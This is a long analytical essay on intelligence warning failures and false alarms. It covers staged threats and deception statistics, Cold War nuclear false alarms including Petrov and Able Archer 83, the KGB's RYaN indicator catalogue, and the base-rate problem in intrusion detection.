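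Conditioning works best with signs that the attacker can easily repeat, so it helps to look for signs that are hard to repeat. Egypt could call up reservists every month, but it could hardly have the Soviet Union evacuate its advisers' families each time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such an evacuation happens before one attack in three and in one ordinary month in 300, a likelihood ratio of 100. If the evacuation is independent of the call-up, it would raise the conditioned estimate from 1.5% to about 60%. The estimate of an analyst who thought war almost impossible would rise much less.

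### Staging a threat

Conversely, an actor can stage alarming activity without intending the attack it suggests. One purpose is to exhaust the observer. Egypt gained some useful training from every exercise it held, but mobilising in reply would have placed a heavy burden on Israel by taking workers away from their jobs. If Israel stopped responding, however, Egypt could attack.

Defenders at Brest learned to ignore repeated activity, but defenders can also learn to react to it, which lets an attacker draw their forces to the wrong place. On the night of 17 August 1943, British bombers attacked the German rocket research site at Peenemünde. The British had for some time sent small groups of fast Mosquito bombers to Berlin along a regular route, and that night eight more drew 203 German fighters to the city. Of the 597 bombers sent to Peenemünde, 40 were lost, and one German account estimated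 that another 160 might have been lost without the ruse.

The Army manual gives a simple model of this. If an attacker can choose between two places and the defender can protect only one, the attacker has an even chance of finding its target undefended. With *n* equally plausible places, the chance is 1 − 1/*n*, or two in three for three places and nine in ten for ten. In practice, false threats soon stop being plausible. Planners of the 1943 invasion of Sicily dropped several of them, partly because the Germans might have noticed that Sicily was almost the only place nobody was threatening.

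Physical evidence can also expose a staged threat. In 1941 Germany pretended to prepare an invasion of southern England to conceal its coming attack on the Soviet Union. The plan called for eight infantry divisions to land at four places, and the preparations included swimming lessons and practice assaults on beaches. The British had good reason not to believe the threat, because Germany had only five landing barges and ten fishing boats available to carry the force.

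False alarms can also provoke a war. In May 1967 Soviet officials told Egypt, wrongly, that Israel was massing troops against Syria. Egypt moved its army into Sinai, Israel mobilised, and within a month they were fighting. Historians still disagree about why Moscow passed on the report. Israel was reacting to real Egyptian troops, so the report could lead to war without deceiving Israel.

### Counting deceptions

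In *Stratagem*, the political scientist Barton Whaley (1969) made the first large attempt to measure such tricks, examining battles between 1914 and 1968. A summary of the results printed with Davis and Grabo's talk covers 168 battles in 17 wars. Attackers lost one of 50 battles with intense surprise and 30 of 50 without initial surprise. Secrecy alone accounted for only 4 of 61 strategic surprises, while deception was a main or significant cause of 82% of them. Whaley concluded that planning a deception made surprise eight times more likely.

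Whaley's own account of the method shows a serious problem with the comparison. About halfway through the work, Whaley began searching closely for deception whenever a report mentioned surprise. Suppose deception occurs in half of all battles and has no effect on surprise. A researcher who finds 90% of it when looking hard and 30% otherwise would record deception in 45% of the surprise attacks and 15% of the rest, a threefold difference produced by the search. Whaley also treated lopsided casualties and unexpectedly good results as clues that surprise or deception had occurred, so some of the link between surprise and success may come from how Whaley identified cases.

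In *Military Deception in Focus*, Skeffington later drew 40 historical battles at random and found deception in between 30% and 53% of them, compared with earlier estimates above 80%. Random sampling is a better way to measure how common deception is. The result does not directly contradict Whaley's 82%, which refers only to strategic surprises, but it shows that applying his figure to warfare in general would be misleading.

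The CIA took up the subject around 1980. *Deception Maxims: Fact and Folklore*, a paper from its Office of Research and Development, tested traditional advice against historical cases. In 110 of 131 cases (84%), the deceiver had built on something the target already believed. The Army manual, which dates the paper to June 1981, drew on this research for much of its doctrine. Heuer (1981) similarly argued in *Strategic Deception, Counterdeception* that a target is easier to deceive when the deceiver knows how it thinks. The Egyptian reports of fear in 1973 fit this pattern.

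The manual reports that surprise followed in 67% of cases with deception but no false alerts, and in 92% of cases that combined false alerts with other deception. It then gives 23 successes out of 23 for what seems to be the same combination, without explaining the difference. The gap is large whichever figure is right, but a collection of remembered battles will tend to leave out failed ruses and false alerts that led to nothing. The percentages are also of limited use to someone watching a border, who needs to know the chance of an attack after a series of alarms, not the chance that an attack preceded by false alerts will come as a surprise. Most such alarms probably end quietly and go uncounted.

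### Can better procedure prevent surprise?

In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), the political scientist Richard Betts argued that warning failures are inevitable. Reforms can reduce them, but each has a drawback that may cause the next failure. A government that assumes the worst will miss fewer attacks, but it will spend money on many alerts and may frighten its rival into mobilising. Its false alarms will also make officials less responsive to later warnings. Several competing agencies are less likely to share one mistaken theory, but they give leaders more chances to choose the assessment they prefer. A devil's advocate soon becomes easy to ignore, because disagreeing is their job.

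After the 1973 war, Israel's Agranat Commission wanted more bodies to assess intelligence, so that military intelligence would no longer have a near monopoly. This should help when one agency is attached to a bad theory, but not much if every agency had learned from the same quiet summer that Egyptian call-ups were routine.

Teaching analysts to suspect deception can also lead them to dismiss real evidence. In 1940 a German aircraft made a forced landing in Belgium with officers carrying genuine secret plans to attack that country and the Netherlands. The Army manual says that the authorities thought the papers were a plant, since nobody would be so careless with real ones.

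Betts's critics can point to much more ordinary failures than these dilemmas. Davis and Grabo complained in 1972 that American analysts received almost no training in warning or deception, and that the Pentagon library catalogue had no entry for either subject. Operational planners often failed to tell the analysts what American forces were doing, despite a presidential directive. *From Spring Part Two*, a US National Security Agency history, answers "yes and no" to whether 1968 was an intelligence failure. It cites a scholar's view that the military's later warning system would almost certainly have produced a warning. In Israel, forwarding Siman-Tov's paper would have had no downside.

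These improvements are worth having, which Betts did not deny, but they do not remove the trade-off between misses and false alarms. Elazar's alert of 5 October eased that trade-off because it cost far less than calling up the whole reserve, so it was justified at a lower probability of war. The alert was still not enough for the attack that came. Exercises could still provide cover half a century later, before Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and Hamas's attack on Israel in 2023.

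### Whether intentions can be known at all

Some scholars think the difficulty is more basic than procedure. In *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (2014), Sebastian Rosato argued that great powers cannot be confident about one another's present intentions, let alone future ones. He reasoned that leaders keep their real plans secret, and that the evidence others can see, such as arms purchases, alliances and form of government, usually fits both peaceful and aggressive aims. Even a correct reading can become wrong when circumstances or leaders change, as the reading of Moscow did in August 1968.

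Charles Glaser, an international relations theorist who debated the point with Rosato, gives more weight to behaviour that requires a sacrifice. An aggressive state gives up more than a peaceful one when it shows some kinds of restraint, so restraint should shift an observer's estimate even if it never brings certainty. Yarhi-Milo's archival work is also hard to reconcile with a strong version of Rosato's claim, since the leaders it covers did form judgements of their adversaries and revise them. But that proves only that governments treat intentions as knowable. Chamberlain also formed a firm impression of Hitler when they met, and he was wrong.

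Much of the disagreement depends on how much confidence one demands. Rosato argues persuasively that a government should rarely feel sure its rival is peaceful, especially over many years. A warning officer has to judge only the next few days or weeks, and can be useful without being sure. On 5 October 1973, Israel needed only to think an attack likely enough to justify calling up more of its reserves. It could have made that judgment without knowing what Sadat had decided.

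## 1979 to 1995: false missile alarms and the KGB's count of war signs

American officers watching for nuclear missiles had minutes to weigh the evidence, compared with the weeks Israel's leaders had in 1973. A missile launched from Soviet territory would take about half an hour to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast could arrive much sooner. Both superpowers therefore relied on satellites, radars and computers for tactical warning. Four false alarms between 1979 and 1995 became well known. In the same period, the KGB sought strategic warning of an American attack by monitoring signs of preparation, such as blood bank stocks and activity in the White House car park.

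### How often American officers had to check

After two alarms in June 1980, US senators Hart and Goldwater investigated the warning system. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), explains that satellites looked for the heat of a missile's engine and ground radars then looked for the missile itself. The two methods detect different physical effects, so each can check the other. The data went to NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command in Colorado. NORAD sent its analysis to Strategic Air Command in Nebraska, which controlled the bombers, and to the Pentagon's command centre and its backup in Maryland. These three posts also received some satellite and radar data directly.

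When the data were ambiguous, duty officers at the four posts held a conference call known as a missile display conference. If the threat still seemed possible, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A missile attack conference would have brought in the president.

| | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Routine missile display conferences | 1,544 | 2,159 |
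| Display conferences on a possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment conferences | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack conferences | 0 | 0 |

The routine calls all followed a change to the sensors or a real detection by them, since satellites sensitive enough to detect every launch also pick up other sources of heat. Separately, NORAD's spokesmen thought computer and communications faults produced false data two or three times a year, but nobody had kept records before June 1980.

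Two of the four threat assessment conferences concerned real objects. In October 1979, an old rocket body about to fall out of orbit triggered a false launch report from a radar on the Pacific coast. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* describes what was probably the same alarm. It left William Odom, a White House military aide, wondering how to use the remaining four or five minutes. In March 1980, the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles in a training exercise. Odom (1980) reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that the area one of them might reach included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

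### Test data on live screens, November 1979

On 9 November 1979, American command posts saw what looked like a massive Soviet strike. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, says 1,400 missiles appeared on the screens. The missiles came from software designed to simulate a convincing Soviet attack, which NORAD used to test its computers and which had somehow fed the live warning display.

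According to Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, land-based missile crews received a preliminary warning. At least ten fighters took off, as did the plane from which the president would command a nuclear war, but the president was not aboard. Officers then checked the original satellite and radar data, found no missiles and cancelled the alert.

Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. Burr (2012), in *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, calls this a distortion, because NORAD's commander later admitted that his staff could not reproduce the failure. The Defense Department moved testing and training to a separate site. This was sensible even though the exact cause was unknown, because it kept simulated attacks away from the live computers.

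Sources also disagree about the date of the most famous detail of the episode. According to a memoir by the former CIA director Robert Gates, Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning. Odom reported 250 Soviet missiles and then 2,200, and called again to cancel the warning a minute before Brzezinski meant to telephone Carter. Burr places this in November 1979, and Kimball (2019) places it on 3 June 1980. The hour fits June better, since Forden says the November alarm started shortly before 9 a.m. The June screens also showed similar numbers, 200 missiles and later 2,020. But Gates blamed an exercise tape, which fits only November, so the story may combine the two alarms.

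Moscow learned of the November alarm, probably from the American press. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger", and Washington replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable". Reporters later asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see an American alert on their warning systems and respond with their own. An unnamed official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones. Aircraft had taken off in response to the false alarm, and Soviet observers could have misread those flights.

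### A faulty chip, June 1980

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. The messages had the same format as an attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In 1980 a chip costing less than 50 cents began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random.

On 28 May one command post saw 2,020 missiles for six seconds and another briefly saw 9,000, but nobody called a conference. The fault returned on 3 June. Podvig (2023), in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, reconstructed that night from documents that disagree in places:

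| Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:25 a.m. | Strategic Air Command's screen shows 2 submarine missiles, then 200 |
| 2:27 | Its duty officer orders bomber and tanker crews to start their engines |
| 2:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected a launch |
| 2:31 | Strategic Air Command's screen shows 2,020 intercontinental missiles |
| 2:37 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 submarine missiles |
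| 2:39 | The Pentagon duty officer calls a missile display conference |
| 2:49 | The duty officer raises it to a threat assessment conference |
| 2:51 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 2:54 | NORAD formally reports that there is no attack |
| 2:57 | The conference ends |

At one point a screen showed 220 missiles that had already landed. According to Hart and Goldwater, all the posts decided within minutes that the data were false. The sensors showed nothing, the numbers did not resemble a plausible attack, and different posts saw different numbers. In November the test data had shown a plausible attack, so officers had relied more on the sensors.

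NORAD then ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and on 6 June the false missile warnings reappeared. Strategic Air Command sent its crews to their aircraft again and took 17 minutes to end the alert.

The chip doesn't explain everything, because, as Podvig points out, random 2s could not produce the 9,000 missiles of 28 May or the six that the Pentagon saw on 6 June. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter that NORAD could not make the suspected circuit fail again in tests, although a contractor's later analysis still blamed it. A design fault made the problem worse, because NORAD's officers had no screen showing what their system was sending and could truthfully report that all was clear while it transmitted warnings of an attack. NORAD added such a screen and changed the format of the test message. Strategic Air Command told its duty officer to compare NORAD's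 warning with the direct sensor data, under most conditions, before alerting the crews.

Senators Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war, because people had judged the data correctly and taken no irrevocable step. Podvig is less reassured, because officers could see that the satellites and radars showed no attack, yet kept following procedures triggered by the display that did. They even called the senior conference ten minutes after the first one, when everyone apparently knew the data were wrong. The senators say this was done to tell all parties that there was no threat, an explanation Podvig finds too generous. Both assessments seem fair, since the officers reached the right conclusion quickly but were slow to stop the alert.

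The senators also asked whether officers would recognise a real attack that followed a burst of false data. An enemy able to cause false data could condition officers to dismiss a real warning, much as German operators had conditioned the British to ignore radar jamming in 1942.

### Sunlight on clouds, September 1983

The Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites were aimed towards the edge of the Earth, where a rising missile would stand out against black space. The angle was also meant to reduce reflections from clouds and snow. Shortly after midnight Moscow time on 26 September 1983, the sun, a satellite and the American missile fields lined up so that high clouds reflected unusually strong sunlight towards the satellite's sensor. The system reported several missile launches. Forden thinks this may have been the first such alignment since the system became operational the year before.

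Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov commanded the bunker south of Moscow that received the data. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) emphasises the political tension at the time, when NATO was about to deploy new American missiles in Europe. Petrov nevertheless decided that the alarm was false, later explaining that nobody starts a war with only five missiles.

Petrov's superiors had told him repeatedly that an American first strike would be massive, so a report of five launches was more likely to mean a fault than an attack. A fixed idea about the enemy had misled Israeli analysts ten years earlier, but this one led Petrov to the right conclusion. It would not have helped him if sunlight had caused the warning system to report hundreds of launches.

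Accounts differ on what Petrov did next. In Forden's version, he refused to pass the alarm to his superiors. In another, the computer automatically sent the alarm up the chain of command, and Petrov told the higher command post that it was false.

It is also unclear how near the Soviet Union came to retaliating. In an interview for Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020), Podvig said that the standard Soviet and Russian procedure is to wait for nuclear explosions on home territory before retaliating. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, in *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), reported that some Soviet missile crews could launch within three minutes of an order during exercises. That speed does not show that their leaders would have ordered a launch because of a warning from one new satellite system. Petrov made a good decision under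 pressure, but the popular claim that he single-handedly prevented a nuclear war goes beyond the evidence.

### A research rocket, January 1995

A real rocket launch set off the alarm of 25 January 1995. Norwegian and American scientists had launched a large rocket from Andøya, off Norway, to study the northern lights. It climbed to nearly 930 miles on a path away from Russia. To Russian radar operators, it resembled a missile from an American submarine that might explode high in the atmosphere and blind their radars before a larger attack. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached them.

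The operators alerted a duty general, who passed the warning to the highest levels, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control*. Within minutes they could see that the rocket was flying away from Russia. Forden adds that Russian satellites were still watching the American missile fields, so they would have shown that no mass launch had followed.

Accounts differ on how serious the alarm was. President Boris Yeltsin announced the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase, which linked him to his commanders, for the first time. The former CIA official Peter Pry called the incident the most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age. In PONARS Eurasia's *Could Norway Trigger a Nuclear War?*, the former Russian diplomat Nikolai Sokov accepted that the alert had reached the briefcase, but said that it reportedly never reached the launch crews. He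 also found little if any hard evidence for a related fear, that Russia had a system that could have launched missiles automatically.

Podvig told Russia Matters that the alarm probably did not reach Yeltsin that day, and found it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene afterwards. The Russian newspaper *Kommersant* suggested at the time that Moscow welcomed a chance to remind the world of its nuclear weapons because its military reputation had suffered in Chechnya. Yeltsin had a reason to make his announcement whether or not it was true, so it is weak evidence of what happened.

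### RYaN: a catalogue of 292 signs

The Russian radar operators had to work out the purpose of a real rocket. The KGB had taken on a much larger version of that problem in 1979, when its foreign intelligence branch asked a research institute for ways to detect preparations for a Western nuclear strike. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, a collection of translated East German files with commentaries by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, traces the resulting programme, called RYaN, a Russian abbreviation for "nuclear missile attack".

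Brezhnev and Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, announced the KGB's programme to count signs of war at a closed conference of its officers in May 1981. Officers in Western countries received their first instructions that November, according to Fischer's CIA study *A Cold War Conundrum* (1997). Fischer could not establish exactly what prompted the programme, which began months after President Reagan took office. He thought American naval and air operations close to the Soviet Union and memories of Germany's surprise attack in 1941 had contributed.

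A telegram of February 1983 gave the KGB's London station seven immediate tasks and thirteen longer-term ones. Officers were to look for evacuation sites and shelters, estimate the blood banks' stocks, and watch the people who would make a nuclear decision, as well as church leaders and bankers. By October the institute had filled seven binders with possible signs.

The surviving catalogue, dated November 1984, contains 292 indicators, more than twice the 123 on the American list of the early 1960s. They cover politics, the armed forces, intelligence services, civil defence and the economy. Some concern activity around government buildings in Washington, including the White House car park, and one concerns the treatment of the most important documents in the US National Archives. East German officers also watched for the mass slaughter of cattle, growing oil stocks and officials suddenly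 moving their families.

The KGB created 300 posts for sending and evaluating this information. Benjamin Fischer writes in his commentary on the files that the KGB had filled only 50 of them by mid-1984 because it struggled to find qualified people. In 1986 the foreign intelligence branch of the Stasi, East Germany's security ministry, reported that it could cover 226 of the indicators, or 77 per cent, "to varying degree". This figure measures how many signs its officers could watch, not what they saw or how well any of the signs would have predicted an attack.

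Nate Jones, another commentator, finds the full catalogue more rational than the shorter list historians had before. Its compilers had, for instance, identified two presidential aircraft equipped for nuclear war. Fischer objects that many of the signs suit an earlier age, when countries needed weeks to mobilise. About a third of American strategic nuclear forces were always on alert and could have attacked without preparations such as stocking blood banks.

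Fischer's objection is strong for a surprise attack, which RYaN was meant to detect. If the attacker needs few visible preparations, seeing none is weak evidence that no attack is coming. The catalogue would have been more useful for a war that grew out of a long crisis, when a government might well move families and stock hospitals. Erich Mielke, the head of the Stasi, repeatedly asked the KGB to consider other ways a war could start, but the Soviet side ignored him.

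Neither service seems to have ranked or weighted the indicators, or decided how many should raise an alarm. As an invented example, suppose each of the 226 had a 2 per cent chance of appearing in any month for an innocent reason, independently of the others. Four or five would appear in an average month, and a month with none would come about once in eight years. Without a baseline for each indicator, an analyst could not tell whether five in a month was unusual.

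### The computer model

The KGB also had a computer model of Soviet and American strength, which American sources call VRYAN. According to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, it began operating in 1979 and reportedly used 40,000 weighted elements. Military and economic specialists chose factors they thought had been decisive in the Second World War, and about 200 KGB employees entered new data.

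The model assigned a fixed value of 100 to the combined military, economic and political power of the United States. Its designers thought the Soviet Union would be safe from an American first strike with a score of 60, but preferred 70 to leave a margin. By 1984 the Soviet score had fallen to 45. If it fell below 40, the KGB and military leaders were to warn the political leadership that they could not guarantee the country's security. According to a partly censored passage, the Soviet Union would attack first within a few weeks of the score falling below 40.

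The model could estimate relative power but not detect an American decision to attack. KGB analysts linked the two by assuming that the United States might strike if it became sufficiently superior. A score of 45 was evidence of American plans only if that assumption was right. Because the score included the economy, rapid American growth could have pushed it towards 40 even if the United States had added no missiles.

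The board suggested that a numerical model might have appealed to Soviet leaders, most of whom had trained as engineers, and reported that they received the model's results monthly. But it found no evidence that the model was tied to military plans, and could not tell how much the results influenced the Politburo, the party's ruling committee. The claim about a pre-emptive attack is therefore much less well supported than the claim that a model existed. Fischer also describes a computer-assisted KGB estimate from early 1981 that the Soviet Union was losing the Cold War.

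In the Stasi files, Markus Wolf, who ran East German foreign intelligence, noted that the Soviets had not always carried out their past plans for computer applications. He may have meant software for processing the indicators rather than the strength model, so his remark doesn't refute the board's account.

### How Moscow's questions became evidence

Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, called RYaN "a vicious circle of intelligence collection and assessment". Moscow told its officers which signs to look for and required them to report alarming information even if they doubted it. When similar reports arrived from several capitals, Moscow treated them as confirmation and asked for more.

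An officer in London might see an appeal for blood donors, think it routine, and report it anyway because blood supplies are on the list of war signs. If officers used their own judgement, they might send such a report six times in ten before an attack and two times in ten otherwise, a likelihood ratio of 3. If they must report every appeal, and appeals are equally common whether or not an attack is coming, the ratio is 1 and the report should not change the estimated chance of an attack.

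If Moscow still gives each report a ratio of 3 and treats the reports as independent, five of them would multiply the odds of an attack by 243. Starting odds of 1 to 999 would become 243 to 999, a probability of about 20 per cent. Five more reports, sent because Moscow had asked for them, would raise the probability to about 98 per cent, even though nobody had lied and the real danger had not changed.

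American deception may have made this worse. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board quoted an FBI comment that US agencies had sometimes given double agents material that could suggest preparations for a pre-emptive attack. The board also found that American officials had trouble matching secret US military activity with Soviet reactions to it, a problem the CIA had identified in 1954.

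It is uncertain how strongly the loop affected Soviet leaders. Gordievsky could describe the pressure on officers in London better than the thinking in Moscow. Another former KGB officer, Yuri Shvets, recalled that information from RYaN went into the Politburo's daily briefing books. But Vadim Bakatin, the last head of the KGB, said the programme amounted to regular reports that no country was about to drop nuclear bombs. The monthly summaries that survive from 1986 to 1989 partly support him. For instance, the reporting on NATO's 1987 Able Archer exercise correctly described the move to a war footing as simulated. No summary from November 1983 has been found.

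### Able Archer 83

Able Archer was a NATO exercise in which headquarters staff rehearsed the decision to use nuclear weapons. The 1983 exercise began on 7 November, as part of a larger series called Autumn Forge. Schaefer and colleagues show that several of its features matched signs in the KGB catalogue, and the National Security Archive (2013) gives further details:

| Sign in the catalogue | What happened in autumn 1983 |
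|---|---|
| Large-scale military exercises | Autumn Forge, including Able Archer |
| Large transfers of US troops by air | 170 flights under radio silence brought 19,000 soldiers to Europe |
| Preparation of gear against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons | Participants wore protective gear |
| Mobilisation | Staff moved to an alternate war headquarters after simulated chemical attacks |
| Major changes in communications, including orders to deploy nuclear weapons | Staff practised new nuclear release procedures with a new message format |

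The National Security Archive reports that participants also sometimes mistakenly called B-52 bomber flights nuclear "strikes". Some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads.

The comparison is limited because the surviving catalogue dates from a year after the exercise, so the KGB may have added some signs after seeing them in 1983. The table also does not show which of these activities Soviet observers detected.

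During the Able Archer exercise, the Soviet Union put some air forces in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert. Gordievsky recalled that on 8 or 9 November Moscow also told its stations that American bases were on alert, and gave the countdown to a nuclear attack as one possible explanation. There was no such alert at the bases. The American officers in charge of the exercise saw signs of the unusual Soviet alert and did not respond with one of their own.

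The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board concluded in 1990 that the United States might have put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". It thought Soviet leaders had genuinely feared a first strike, perhaps under cover of an exercise. That fear was dangerous because Soviet war plans called for striking first if a NATO nuclear attack seemed imminent. The board also pointed to actions that took more effort than speeches. Before 1980, some Soviet submarines had to be ready to launch within four hours, but by the middle of the decade they could be ready within 20 minutes. The army had also stopped helping with the harvest, a step it had last taken before the 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia.

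Sceptics emphasise how limited the November alert was. An essay in War on the Rocks cites a 1984 American intelligence estimate, according to which a government expecting a nuclear attack would have readied much more than selected air units. Records of private conversations also show that Soviet leaders had some doubt that the United States would attack. In 1981 Andropov told Mielke that the United States was preparing for war but was not willing to start one. In May 1983 the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told the Politburo that the Americans would not dare use nuclear missiles without enough reason.

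In 1997 Fischer judged that Soviet fears had probably been genuine, though exaggerated. He revised this view after seeing the East German files, writing that the stark tone of the KGB telegrams had mesmerised him and that Soviet leaders had been nervous but not terrified.

The limited alert is good evidence that Moscow did not think an attack likely that week. It is weaker evidence that Moscow saw no danger at all, since a partial alert can be sensible even when an attack is unlikely, as Israel's was on 5 October 1973. The sources support the view that Soviet leaders had a real and lasting fear of American intentions, but they do not show that those leaders were close to ordering a launch. The greater risk may have been that a false alarm would occur during the Able Archer exercise. Petrov's satellite alarm came six weeks before it, and his superiors might have found the alarm harder to dismiss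 if it had come during the exercise.

American analysts had their own difficulty reading the Soviet reaction. Two estimates in 1984 concluded that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent war, and treated their statements to the contrary as propaganda. The board thought this was wrong, but it objected even more to the analysts' confidence in a single explanation. It wanted them to compare three:

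- the Soviet Union was using propaganda to slow the American military build-up
- a power struggle in Moscow had given some leaders reason to exaggerate the threat
- Soviet leaders really feared an American attack

For each possible explanation, analysts would estimate both its probability and the danger of wrongly rejecting it. An official who thought real fear was the least likely explanation might still change a provocative exercise, because ignoring that fear could help start a war. Reagan seems to have reached a similar conclusion without such an estimate. According to the National Security Archive, he wrote in his diary a week after Able Archer ended that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that someone should reassure them.

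### Doubts inside the programme

In August 1984 Lev Shapkin, a deputy head of KGB foreign intelligence, discussed RYaN with Wolf. Shapkin said the indicators needed to be more precise and raised "the problem of not getting deceived" by them. He also said they needed to stay clear-headed about the whole programme. Wolf added in his notes that analysts must keep asking whether events really amounted to a crisis.

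Jones reads these remarks as worry that a false warning could lead to a pre-emptive Soviet attack. That is plausible, though the record of the meeting does not mention Able Archer or any false report from it. At the same meeting, Shapkin described plans to expand RYaN. The Stasi began its own systematic collection only in 1985 and continued it into 1989, even though Wolf and his officers privately considered the work a waste of time.

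More checks by more officers could not resolve Wolf's concern as easily as they could resolve the American alarms. The false warning of June 1980 implied that hundreds or thousands of missiles were in the air. Satellites and radars would almost certainly have detected them, so the lack of detections was strong evidence that the missiles did not exist. Satellites could help even in 1995, when the rocket was real, because an attack on Russia would soon have involved more launches for them to detect.

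There was no such quick test for Able Archer. More sensors would have confirmed that troops had flown to Europe, staff had changed headquarters and new coded messages were in use, all of which was true of the exercise. The KGB and the Stasi also had well-placed agents at NATO headquarters, who supplied detailed information on how the alliance would detect and respond to a Warsaw Pact attack. But the two services decided that NATO could use the same procedures to launch an attack of its own.

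## 1999 to 2016: why a search for rare attackers yields mostly false alarms

The KGB seems never to have worked out how often its 292 signs would appear when nobody was planning an attack. Computer security researchers met the same problem in the 1990s with intrusion detection systems, programs that search a network's activity records for signs of a break-in. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that such a program is limited more by its ability to avoid false alarms than by its ability to catch break-ins.

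The programs work in two main ways. Signature detection looks for actions that someone has already listed as signs of attack, much as the National Indications Center did with its indicators. Anomaly detection learns a baseline for each user or computer and flags departures from it. Anomaly detectors might catch new kinds of attack that signature detectors have trouble with, but an attacker may be able to train them to treat the intrusion as normal.

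One formula, a version of Bayes' rule, gives the chance that an alarm from either kind is real:

P(attack | alarm) = (b × d) ÷ (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Here *b* is the base rate, the share of all cases examined that are attacks. The detection rate, *d*, is the share of attacks that set off the alarm, and the false-alarm rate, *f*, is the share of harmless cases that set it off. The false-alarm rate is easy to confuse with the share of alarms that are false. A detector can have a false-alarm rate of 1% even though 97% of its alarms are false.

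The journal version of the argument, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applies the formula to an imaginary office with about two dozen users, whose computers produce a million activity records a day. Two intrusions a day leave ten records each, so the base rate is 20 in a million, or 0.00002.

| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---:|---:|---:|
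| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 66% |
| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 58% |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 2% |

Missing three intrusions in ten hardly changes how useful an alarm is, but raising the false-alarm rate a hundredfold makes alarms almost useless. At the higher rate, the office's one security officer, who probably has other duties, would face about 100 false alarms a day.

Axelsson doubted that anyone would keep checking the alarms. Studies of power stations, paper mills and large ships suggested that most operators would have stopped trusting a device by the time half its alarms were false. Security staff had also known since at least the 1940s that the best time for a burglar to tackle an alarm system is during working hours, when false alarms have conditioned the guards to be lax, without any effort by the burglar.

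In published tests of the time, anomaly detectors had false-alarm rates at least ten times too high for the imaginary office. Some signature detectors came close to the required rate, but in the largest test their detection rates fell sharply on new attacks. Axelsson acknowledged that the base rate was only an assumption. But even with ten times as many intrusions, only 17% of alarms from the detector in the last row would be real.

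### A daily watch for war

The same calculation applies to guarding a border. Suppose a rival attacks once in ten years, and a detector checks every day for an imminent attack. The detector catches 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1% of quiet days.

| Over ten years | Attack coming | No attack coming |
|---|---:|---:|
| Days | 1 | 3,649 |
| Expected alarms | 0.99 | 36.49 |

Of the 37.48 expected alarms, 0.99 are therefore correct, or about 2.6%. Perfect detection would raise that only to 2.7%. An alarm would have even odds of being correct if the false-alarm rate fell to about 0.027% a day, or roughly one false alarm in ten years.

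When the detector raises no alarm, there is almost always no attack, but this is little evidence that the detector works. A broken detector that never raised an alarm would be right on 3,649 days out of 3,650.

These rates also depend on how often the detector checks. If it checked every hour, with a false alarm in 1% of quiet hours, it would raise about 876 false alarms in ten years. A buyer therefore learns very little from an advertised 1% false-alarm rate unless the supplier also states what the percentage is of.

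It would be hard to confirm that a warning system had a false-alarm rate as low as 0.027%. To be 95% confident that the rate was no higher, a tester would need about thirty years of quiet days without a false alarm, and the rival's habits would have to stay the same throughout. The detection rate would be even harder to measure, because those thirty years would contain only about three attacks. A figure such as 99% for a system that warns of war must come from simulations, exercises or more common events.

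### Second detectors and crises

One way to reduce false alarms is to require two detectors to agree. One alarm has a likelihood ratio of 0.99 ÷ 0.01, or 99. If a second detector is just as good and its mistakes are independent of the first's, two alarms have a ratio of 99 × 99, or 9,801. Together they raise the odds of an attack from 1:3,649 to 9,801:3,649, a probability of about 73%. Requiring both alarms lowers the detection rate only from 99% to 98%.

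If the two detectors always raise false alarms on the same days, the second alarm adds nothing and the probability stays at 2.6%. Even a modest overlap makes the second alarm much less informative. Suppose the second detector raises a false alarm on 1% of quiet days overall, but on 10% of the quiet days when the first detector has raised one. Two alarms then mean a probability of about 21% instead of 73%.

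The American satellites and radars of 1980 were close to independent, but detectors that watch for preparations for an attack are much less likely to be. During a large exercise, tanks appear in photographs and radio traffic increases, so a program that reads the photographs and another that counts the signals will both raise an alarm. Both alarms have the same harmless cause, and neither comes from a sensor error.

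A human reviewer is not a fully independent check either, because they usually know that the machine has raised an alarm. People also raise false alarms themselves. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, analysed more than 60,000 judgements by national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners, and found that the officials were overwhelmingly overconfident and especially prone to false positives.

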